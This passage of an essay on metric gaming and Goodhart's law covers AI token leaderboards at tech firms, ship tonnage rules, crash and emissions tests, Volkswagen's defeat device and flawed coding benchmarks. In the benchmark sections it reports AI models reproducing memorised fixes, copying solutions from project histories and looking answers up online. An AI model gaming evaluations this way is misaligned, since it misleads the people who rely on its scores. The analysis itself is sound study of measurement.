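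Until 2024, DORA ranked teams as low, medium, high or elite performers. In 2025, according to RedMonk, it replaced these levels with seven types of team, based on eight measures that include burnout and time spent on valuable work. The new types aren't ranked, so a manager can't easily order a team to move up.

### Ranking engineers by AI use

By 2026, many companies were also measuring how much AI their engineers used, often in tokens. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers by the software company Adaptavist. Of those developers, 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance measure, 52% said they used AI more than necessary to meet expectations, and 47% said their employer judged them on how much AI they used rather than the quality of their work.

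An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered all of the company's more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest token users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their count. The highest-ranked person averaged 281 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily.

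Most details of how engineers raised their numbers come from anonymous interviews in a newsletter for software engineers. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes a Microsoft engineer who asked an AI tool questions that the documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long. Microsoft's dashboards also tracked the percentage of code written by AI, and the engineer used an agent even for work that would have been much faster by hand. At Salesforce, where a tool displayed an expected minimum of $170 a month in AI spending, engineers asked for whole programs unrelated to their jobs. Some looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

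The engineers were gaming the token count, because they knew the work was useless. But one long-serving engineer at Meta told Gergely that the company might have wanted the usage itself, as training data for its next coding model. If that guess is right, the token count was close to the real goal and the leaderboard worked.

Amazon is the best-documented case. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, the company set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. It told employees that these figures would not affect their performance evaluations. Several employees believed that managers were watching the figures anyway, and some colleagues gave agents unnecessary work. Austin described this problem with informational measurement. Employees find it hard to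 believe that a manager who can see a number won't use it.

Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, at the end of May. The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* quotes a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." A spokesperson said that a group of employees had created the leaderboard and that Amazon had never meant it to encourage AI use for its own sake. Amazon's announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its purpose of getting people to try the tools, but employees told 404 Media they suspected that Amazon had closed it because of cheating and cost. One employee admitted cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

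Amazon hasn't settled on a consistent view of these measures. In August, *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026) presented 100,000 lines of AI-written code as an achievement. In October, Amazon's new guidelines for engineers called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The guidelines also said that such measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and encouraged managers to compare the heaviest and lightest users on each team. These positions are compatible, because a flawed measure can still help managers decide what to ask about, even if it is a poor basis for bonuses.

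Shopify seems to have managed this better, though the account comes from its engineering head, Farhan Thawar, who runs the system. He told Gergely that he talks to the biggest spenders about what they are building, which would make pointless use embarrassing. The company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off an account's access when spending suddenly jumps.

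The strongest evidence on usage targets comes from outside software. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. More people tried the assistant after the rule began, but many stopped almost exactly at 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. The company then lowered the requirement to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare branches that had changed with branches that hadn't yet.

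Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of that fall was in repeated or off-task queries. The change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales among the sales staff rose by 7%. The higher target had therefore increased mostly repeated and off-task queries while reducing sales, which the company cared about much more. This fits all three parts of Chollet's claim. The improvement from lowering the target without removing it also fits Austin's view that moderate pressure can help.

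The estimated 7% effect on sales is surprisingly large. Cutting 200 monthly queries by 30% removes about 60, and if each took two minutes, that would save two hours, little more than 1% of a working month. Perhaps the requirement also distracted or annoyed people, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

### Cause and unrecorded costs

There is no comparable study of engineers at Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, and the evidence that targets harmed the software there is mostly anecdotal. An engineer at Meta told Gergely that some outages seemed to come from careless AI-generated code by people more concerned with volume than quality. Amazon's shopping site had a series of serious outages in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents described the site's recent availability as poor, but Amazon disputed several details, including the claim that it had introduced new approval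 rules for engineers who use AI. Even if AI-written code caused an outage, the usage target may not have caused it, because the engineer might have used AI for that change anyway.

Cost is easier to establish because someone is billed for the tokens. Gergely estimates that Meta's 60 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at list prices and perhaps over $100 million after discounts. It is hard to tell from the company's records how much of that sum went to useful work and how much was wasted. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". A token leaderboard would rank that engineer the same as someone who used as many tokens by leaving an agent running all night for no purpose.

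Some of the damage may also fall on colleagues. In September 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to review. The sender's token count and lines of code go up, but neither person's dashboard shows the time the colleague loses to reviewing.

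## Cars and ships designed to official measurements

The losses a usage target causes at a software company are hard to measure because few of them appear in its records. Official tests of ships and cars provide better evidence. The authorities publish the metric in full, so anyone can see what it leaves out. Because the products are physical, outsiders can measure an omitted quality themselves, for example by driving a car on ordinary roads or crashing it on the side the test ignores. The rules also change from time to time, so researchers can check whether designs change with them.

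### A tax formula without depth

Britain once taxed merchant ships by their tonnage, which was meant to measure how much cargo they could carry. An act of 1694 multiplied length, breadth and depth and divided the result by 94. In 1720 a new rule replaced the depth with half the breadth, according to Naval Marine Archive's *A review of the British Laws for the Admeasurement of the Tonnage*. The probable reason, according to the website Maritime History of the Great Lakes, is that nobody could measure the depth of a loaded ship, and half the breadth was a fairly accurate average for ships of the time.

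After a small revision in 1773, the formula was

(L − 3B/5) × B × (B/2) / 94

L is the ship's length and B is its breadth, both in feet. Subtracting three-fifths of B from L gives a rough length for the keel, which is shorter than the ship because the bow slopes forward.

A ship 100 feet long and 25 feet wide has a tonnage of 85 × 25 × 12.5 / 94, or about 283. The actual depth makes no difference, so the tonnage is the same whether the hull is 12.5 or 18 feet deep. The table compares three 100-foot hulls, treating each as a box.

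| Breadth | Depth | Area of cross-section | Taxable tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ft | 12.5 ft | 312.5 sq ft | 283 |
| 25 ft | 18 ft | 450 sq ft | 283 |
| 20 ft | 15.6 ft | 312 sq ft | 187 |

The second ship has 44% more room than the first but the same tonnage. The third has the same room as the first but 34% less tonnage.

The narrow hull is less stable. For box-shaped hulls of the same length and weight, the part of stability that comes from breadth is proportional to the cube of the breadth, so narrowing the hull from 25 feet to 20 cuts that part by about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A ship that tips easily can't carry as much sail, and without enough sail it may be unable to get away from a coast when the wind blows toward land.

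### How much damage the formula did

Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1860 article *Tonnage* describes the old merchant ships as "little more than oblong boxes", very narrow and deep, and dangerous at sea. On average, they could carry a third more weight than their registered tonnage. The article blames the tonnage formula for wrecks along the coast after every gale and for an average loss of six ships every four days, or about 550 a year. It doesn't estimate how many ships with better hulls would have sunk in the same storms, so the figure can't show how many losses the formula caused. The 1842 edition had already printed much of the same criticism, so the two articles aren't independent evidence.

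Parliament changed the rule twice. From 1836, surveyors measured the inside of the hull, including its depth, at three points along its length. Builders soon got around this by making ships full in the middle and narrow at the ends, because the three measurements understated the size of such ships. The shipbuilder Alexander Hall of Aberdeen designed a sharp, extended bow for this purpose.

The reform of 1854 made evasion much harder. Surveyors now measured five to thirteen cross-sections, depending on the ship's length, and used them to calculate the hull's volume. Every 100 cubic feet counted as one ton, which kept tonnages close to the old ones. By 1860, according to the Britannica article, new ships were on average five times as long as they were broad, compared with three and a half times before. They were shallower for their breadth, sailed faster and handled bad weather better.

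Later research casts doubt on how much of this was due to the law. The doctoral thesis *Engineering Analysis of 19th Century British Merchant Ships* (Cannon, 2019) used digital models of 61 ships, based on plans and builders' wooden half-models, to estimate how fast each would have sailed. If the old formula had forced builders to make ships too deep for their breadth, the ratio of depth to breadth should have changed soon after 1836, but it hardly changed for about 30 years. The ships did become longer relative to both breadth and depth, which may have made them look shallower. Sailing speeds began to rise around 1830, before either reform, and Cannon concludes that the tonnage laws had a smaller and more gradual effect than historians usually suppose.

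The same models contain some evidence that the formula influenced design. When Cannon applied the old formula to ships built after 1836, their tonnage was higher for their size than that of earlier ships, as one would expect if builders had stopped trying to keep it low. The formula could also have had a strong influence even if designs changed slowly, because people kept buying and selling ships by the old measurement long after the tax had changed. The 61 ships span a century, so only a few date from the years around 1836.

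Cannon's ships all date from 1800 or later, so they can't show what happened when the formula was introduced. If half the breadth was a fair estimate of depth in 1720 but a clear underestimate by 1830, hulls must have become deeper relative to their breadth. The formula is the obvious explanation, though there could be others, such as a growing trade in bulky cargo.

Hall's bow shows that evading a rule can do some good. Finer ships are generally faster, and bows became sharper more quickly after 1836. The law was only part of the reason, because builders were also learning more about how water flows around a hull. But the shape it encouraged happened to sail well, unlike the one encouraged by the old formula.

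### Crash protection on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, rates new cars by crashing them. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, to imitate hitting a tree or pole with one corner. The test is severe because the impact misses the main structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. The rating depends on how well the passenger compartment holds its shape, the forces measured on a dummy in the driver's seat, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

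The barrier was always on the driver's side. Between the start of the test and 2016, manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good". *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
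| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Similar |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Clearly weaker |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Clearly weaker |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Barrier pushed in up to 10 inches further |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Barrier pushed in up to 13 inches further |

The RAV4's door came open, so a passenger could have been thrown out, and the Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off completely. Only these two models had structures that looked different on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side. The Encore instead lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

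Four of the seven cars had a clearly weaker passenger side. For the Tucson and CR-V, the difference was small enough to be ordinary variation between tests. Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals add some bracing on the driver's side.

A second experiment makes it more likely that the test caused the difference. IIHS also runs a moderate overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's width. When the researchers ran it on the passenger's side, the CR-V and the RAV4 both did about as well as on the driver's side. Their explanation is that countries that drive on the left run the same test with the barrier on the other side, so a company that sells the same car worldwide has to protect both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it did not routinely test both sides. The RAV4 was much weaker on one side in that test, but not in the moderate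 overlap test. Two vehicles are a very small sample, but few other studies of the shortcut rule have such a close comparison.

Passenger protection most likely stayed about the same while driver protection improved. The researchers didn't crash older versions of the same models, so the study doesn't show that passengers were worse off than before, and thicker metal on the left of a car shouldn't weaken the right. Fixing the driver's side first also made some sense, since every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to do this if it let them improve more vehicles quickly. Passenger protection still mattered, because more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

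IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). The most urgent remaining problem was protecting passengers' heads with better airbags and belts. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs were rated good (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*), compared with one of seven in 2016. The groups were small and may have contained different models, so the exact improvement is uncertain. Manufacturers had more than a year's warning, because IIHS had said in 2016 that it might add the rating.

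### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. It passed the first of these limits in 2009 and checks compliance with a laboratory test in which the car drives on rollers. A liter of fuel always releases about the same amount of CO₂, so a car that emits 20% more than its official figure also burns about 20% more fuel.

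The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compares cars' official CO2 figures with fuel records that drivers enter on a German website. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars from 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than their official figures, while cars from 2016 emitted about 37% more. An earlier ICCT report put the peak gap higher, at about 42%, according to CleanTechnica (2017). The two reports may differ because company cars, which usually have larger gaps, are rare on the German website.

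Much of the growth probably came from allowances in the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, all of them legal:

- **Rolling resistance.** To set the rollers, manufacturers first measured how quickly a car slowed down when coasting on a track. They could use a smooth track, a light version of the model and hard, low-resistance tires. This was probably the most important allowance.
- **Battery.** The car could start with a full battery and finish with a partly empty one, so the engine burned less fuel to recharge it.
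- **Equipment and temperature.** The laboratory was warm, and the air conditioning was off.
- **Rounding in the maker's favor.** A manufacturer could declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one.

Each of these allowances has a small effect, but the effects multiply. Five allowances that each lower the test figure by 4% would leave road emissions 23% above it. Most of them already existed in 2001, when the gap was 4%. The gap widened because governments tied limits and car taxes to the official figure, which increased the pressure to lower it. Some genuine improvements also widened the gap. A system that switches off the engine when the car stops saves fuel on the road, but it saved more in the old test, where the car stood still for about a quarter of the time.

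### What the newer test changed

The EU began replacing the old test in 2017 with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The new test lasts 30 minutes instead of 20 and covers 14 miles instead of six, with fewer stops, higher speeds and harder acceleration, as CleanTechnica's *European Commission data reveals WLTP standard is deeply flawed* (2024) explains. It also restricts many of the old allowances and accounts for optional equipment that adds weight or drag.

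For cars from 2018, real-world figures were 30% above the official ones under the old test and about 8% above them under the new one. The new test narrowed the gap by raising the official figures by about 20% (1.30 / 1.08 = 1.20), without making any car cleaner.

Since then the gap has grown again, but slowly. In drivers' records, it was about 12% for cars from 2023 and did not rise further in 2024. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to record their own fuel use and distance, which provides a better source. In records from nearly 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for petrol and diesel cars from 2021 and 19% for those from 2023. These figures include ordinary hybrids but not plug-in hybrids. They are higher than the drivers' figures, probably because they include more company cars. The gap also varies by brand, from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat, although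 the brands' customers may drive differently.

The gap can grow without emissions rising. The next table compares the changes in official and road emissions. Its second row comes from the ICCT's earlier report of the same name (2024).

| New cars | Years | Official emissions | Estimated road emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2009–2020 | −26% | −12% |
| Combustion and hybrid | 2009–2022 | −19.5% | −5.8% |
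| All | 2018–2023 | −28% | −15% |
| All except zero-emission | 2018–2023 | −16% | −1% |

Cars became cleaner on the road, but by at most about half as much as the official figures suggest. Since 2018 nearly all the improvement has come from electric cars. Test design is only one influence on road emissions. Buyers have also moved to larger cars, and speed limits affect how people drive. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, estimates that lowering the daytime limit on Dutch motorways from 130 to 100 km/h cut the emissions of petrol and diesel cars by about 3%.

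### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap. They can run on a battery that the owner charges from the grid, or on an engine. Their official figure is roughly

official emissions = U × battery-mode emissions + (1 − U) × engine-mode emissions

U is the *utility factor*, the share of distance that regulators expect the car to cover in battery mode. It rises with the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometer on its engine. With a utility factor of 0.85, its official figure is 24 grams per kilometer. If the owner covers only 30% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 112 grams per kilometer.

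Many owners charge their cars much less than the formula implies. On average, plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figures, and those from 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times as much. The newest data, for cars from 2024, are in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E). The paper compares official averages with fuel-monitor readings from 220,000 cars.

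| Plug-in hybrids registered in | Official emissions | Road emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 g/km | 138 g/km |
| 2024 | 24 g/km | 145 g/km |

Plug-in hybrids' official emissions fell by about 15% while their road emissions rose by 5%. T&E wants stricter rules, but the measurements come from the EU's environment agency. They don't show why road emissions rose. A bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never charges it, and its extra weight makes the engine burn more fuel. The mix of models and owners may also have changed. Plug-in hybrids still emitted 14% less on the road than conventional cars.

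The EU planned to lower the utility factor on November 29, 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed delaying the change until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometers (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). The Commission said this would give manufacturers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges. From 2030, it would regularly update the factor using real driving data. EU governments and the European Parliament can still object. If the delay goes ahead, manufacturers can keep meeting part of their targets by counting electric driving that doesn't happen.

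### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel scandal concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

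In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a *defeat device*. Software in the cars recognized a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then ran the exhaust controls at full strength. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

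A manufacturer that tests a car on hard tires and one that installs a defeat device are both arguably gaming the test, since they deliberately improve the result in ways its designers would reject. The main difference is that using hard tires still works when the regulator knows about it. Regulators knew the old test was lenient, and the remedy was to write a better one. Volkswagen's defeat device depended on hiding from regulators that its cars behaved differently in tests than on the road, and US law already prohibited such devices.

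Some cases are less clear-cut. Several manufacturers sold diesel cars in Europe that reduced their exhaust cleaning in cold or hot weather. They said this protected the engine, a reason EU law accepts in some circumstances. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device. Much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for most of the year, so cars there would have run with reduced cleaning most of the time.

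### Which qualities fell

| Omitted quality | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Stability and handling of ships | Probably got worse during the 18th century, by a disputed amount |
| Crash protection for front passengers | Probably did not improve while protection for drivers did |
| Road emissions of combustion and hybrid cars | Improved, but much less than official emissions |
| Road emissions of plug-in hybrids | Got worse from 2023 to 2024 |
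| Nitrogen oxides from Volkswagen's diesels | Far above the legal limit on the road |

Much of the difference depends on how the metric is physically connected to the quality it omits. A ship has only one breadth, so a builder who reduces it to save tax also reduces stability. The two sides of a car are separate pieces of metal, so strengthening one does not weaken the other, though it uses money and engineering time that could have gone to the other side. Hard tires in a laboratory do not affect a customer's car, which will run on whatever tires the customer buys.

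The crash test is the purest example of the shortcut rule because the driver-side rating remained accurate, and drivers of the RAV4 were well protected. Tonnage was a proxy for cargo capacity, and laboratory emissions were a proxy for road emissions. Both became less accurate as people designed for them, which is Goodhart's law. The old ships are an example of both Goodhart's law and the shortcut rule, because their tonnage understated their cargo and they probably sailed worse.

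## What happens when the metric is changed

Regulators took years to replace the official tests for ships and cars, but an engineering team can change its own metric in an afternoon. AI researchers have replaced several well-known benchmarks since 2024, so there is now some evidence on whether changing to a better metric protects qualities the old one didn't measure.

### One metric to maximize, others to satisfy

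A team that trains twenty versions of a model in a week can use a single metric to sort them and keep the top one. If its members have to weigh accuracy, speed, memory and cost for every version, they will work more slowly and may disagree about which is best.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, recommends a single number for this reason in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a 2018 guide for engineers. To account for qualities that the number omits, Ng suggests maximizing one metric and requiring the others only to pass a threshold. For example, a team might look for the most accurate model that answers within 200 milliseconds. Response time is then a *constraint metric*, which Ng calls a "satisficing" metric.

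The online shop could have chosen its model this way. Suppose the team had also tested an ensemble of ten models, each adding 15 milliseconds.

| Model | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 40 ms |
| Ten-model ensemble | 92% | 150 ms |
| Sixty-model ensemble | 93% | 900 ms |

If the team looks only at accuracy, it picks the sixty-model ensemble, which the shop can't use. The team could instead use a weighted sum, which deducts points from the accuracy for every 100 milliseconds. The model it picks then depends on the size of the deduction.

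| Points deducted per 100 ms | Old model | Ten models | Sixty models | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.96 | 91.85 | 92.10 | Sixty models |
| 0.5 | 89.80 | 91.25 | 88.50 | Ten models |
| 2 | 89.20 | 89.00 | 75.00 | Old model |

The ten-model ensemble wins with any deduction between about 0.13 and 1.8 points. That range is wide, but few teams could say in advance how many points 100 milliseconds are worth. A limit of 200 milliseconds is easier to justify because it comes from the page itself. That limit rules out the sixty-model ensemble, and the ten-model one then wins on accuracy.

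A weighted sum also gives every extra 100 milliseconds the same penalty. For the shop, going from 50 to 150 milliseconds does no harm, while going from 150 to 250 makes the page late, so a limit fits better. A weighted sum would make more sense if the omitted quality were the electricity bill, where every extra unit costs the same.

A quality can still get worse under a constraint until it reaches the threshold. In the formal models, full optimization pushes omitted qualities down to their floor, and a threshold sets that floor where people want it. The shop's response time still rises from 40 milliseconds to 150, and next year's team will probably use most of the remaining 50 milliseconds by adding three more models. The threshold therefore has to be a level the shop would be content with permanently.

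The bigger weakness is that a team can set limits only for qualities it has thought of, so a team that forgot about response time would not have set a limit for it. Ng recommends choosing a first metric quickly, usually within a week, and changing it as soon as it ranks the wrong system first. In one of Ng's examples, a team is comparing two classifiers for a cat picture app, and the one with the lower error rate occasionally lets pornographic images through. Everyone would prefer the other classifier, so the team should change the metric to penalize that mistake heavily.

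### Time limits and efficiency prizes

Kaggle has tried both limits and weighted sums. In many of its contests, entrants now submit code, which Kaggle runs under a time limit, often nine hours. That limit is loose, since with 10,000 test examples it allows more than three seconds for each, and the shop's sixty-model ensemble would pass easily.

Some contests have also offered a separate prize for efficiency. In a 2022 contest on judging the arguments in students' essays, the lowest value of this sum won:

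L / (L₀ − L*) + T / 32,400

L is the entry's prediction error, L₀ is the error of a simple baseline, L* is the lowest error of any entry, and T is the running time in seconds. Since 32,400 seconds is nine hours, an extra hour of running time is as bad as losing a ninth of the best entry's improvement over the baseline. An ensemble that runs for an hour longer to gain a hundredth of that improvement would do worse.

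*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of the winning Kaggle entry in a visual puzzle contest and compares it with the cost of commercial systems, which answered a different set of hidden puzzles.

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Winning Kaggle entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added software that refines its answers | 54% | $31 |

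The added software raised the score by 23 points at about 38 times the cost. The Kaggle entry was much cheaper but less accurate, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the contest's limits from differences in the contestants' resources. Measuring how much the limits reduced accuracy would require running the same winning program with more computing time, and Chollet and colleagues give no such result.

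The same contest had one prize for scores and another for papers, and they went to very different systems. The top-scoring team won $25,000 with an entry built around a model with 4 billion parameters. The best paper won $50,000 for a network with only 7 million parameters. That network solved 8% of the harder puzzles and would have placed fourth on score, but the paper judges could reward an interesting idea. This suggests that the choice of metric affects which kind of system wins, though the judges weren't rewarding small size as such.

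### Two coding benchmarks in one year

Changing a metric can also introduce new faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark. METR later found that maintainers would reject many of the patches that passed it. OpenAI itself said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that the score no longer reliably measured even whether code worked.

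Its reviewers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests covered problems that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

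OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 could reproduce one fix exactly from a short hint, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another from the task's identification number. While solving a different task, GPT-5.2 identified a setting that the tests required but the instructions didn't mention, because it had information from the project's later release notes.

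The 59.4% is a share of the difficult tasks, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth about 6 percentage points. With scores this close to the limit, a model could gain as much from remembering answers as from programming better.

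METR's maintainers had found strict tests to be less of a problem, with an acceptable patch among the rejected ones for only one task in 27. The two findings are compatible because a test may be able to reject a correct solution, but this changes the score only if a model submits such a solution. METR also covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, as explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

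OpenAI then audited the replacement. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged that 200 of these, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken, while experienced engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Besides strict tests, the reviewers found vague or misleading prompts and tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed.

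The top score, 80.3%, is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Leaving aside tasks whose main problem was weak tests, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark was too strict, vague or misleading. A model that failed all of these tasks would score at most about 77%. Models may have guessed what some vague tasks required. They may also have found the answers, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

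OpenAI had something to gain from the benchmark's decline. Its coding agent, Codex, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When the analysis firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index in June, Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook one of Anthropic's agents. But the firm made that decision before OpenAI's audit, and a separate audit of the whole benchmark supports OpenAI's main criticism. That audit, described in the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

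SWE-Bench Pro addressed valid complaints about the older benchmark, such as its small tasks and single programming language. But its tasks came from open-source projects in much the same way, so it had the same kind of fault. Programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, and those tests may reject other good solutions. Neither benchmark scored code quality.

### Scoring whether maintainers would merge the code

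In June 2026, Cognition introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores code quality. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models, so it has an interest in what counts as good code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode* how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and decided what they would require before merging a solution.

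The scoring combines constraints with a weighted sum. Some requirements are "blockers", such as correct behavior or leaving unrelated files alone, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that passes them all gets a weighted score that also includes qualities such as readability, so poor readability alone doesn't reduce the score to zero.

The benchmark checks several qualities that ordinary tests miss. An agent's own new tests must fail on the old code, which shows they would have caught the original bug. Automatic checks limit how many lines and files a solution changes, and a language model judges style and design. To find loopholes, each task's writers also tried to pass it with a deliberately bad solution.

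One task asked for a function that would print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but if somebody later changed the function to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still be printed. This failed a blocker, so the solution scored zero. This kind of fault passes ordinary tests and causes trouble a year later, which is a reason for the zero, though the score seems harsh for something a maintainer could fix in a minute.

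Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. A month later, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, listed the same model at 46.5% on the 100-task set in version 1.1 of the benchmark. The revision had raised its score by 12 points, more than the gap between many competing models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *FrontierCode 1.1* that this version gives zero to any attempt that looks up the solution online.

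In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, including these four:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6% | 45.5% |
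| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place among the eight to sixth, probably not mainly because Cognition had trained it to satisfy the old criteria. Cognition explains in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that it made the model by training Kimi K3 further. If that extra training had mostly taught SWE-2 to do well on the old benchmark, its lead over Kimi K3 should have shrunk, but the table shows that the lead hardly changed, from 5.8 points to 6.2. Kimi K3 probably already lacked whatever the old version failed to measure.

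The old version had made SWE-2 look almost as good as the leaders. The same happened on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra 92.8% to 89.9% on version 2.1 but lost 27.3% to 57.9% on version 4. When nearly every model scores about 90%, a benchmark can't separate a good model from a much better one, but a harder test can.

Cognition published a result that ranks its own model sixth, which gives some reason to trust its benchmark. But Pan and colleagues say the company is refining its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in training, so models may come to fit Cognition's idea of good code better than other people's. Using a language model as a judge adds another risk, because the judge may overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

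### How ARC blocks shortcuts

Chollet had already tried to design a metric that shortcuts couldn't satisfy. He published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper on measuring intelligence. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid of colored squares turning into another. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom of the grid.

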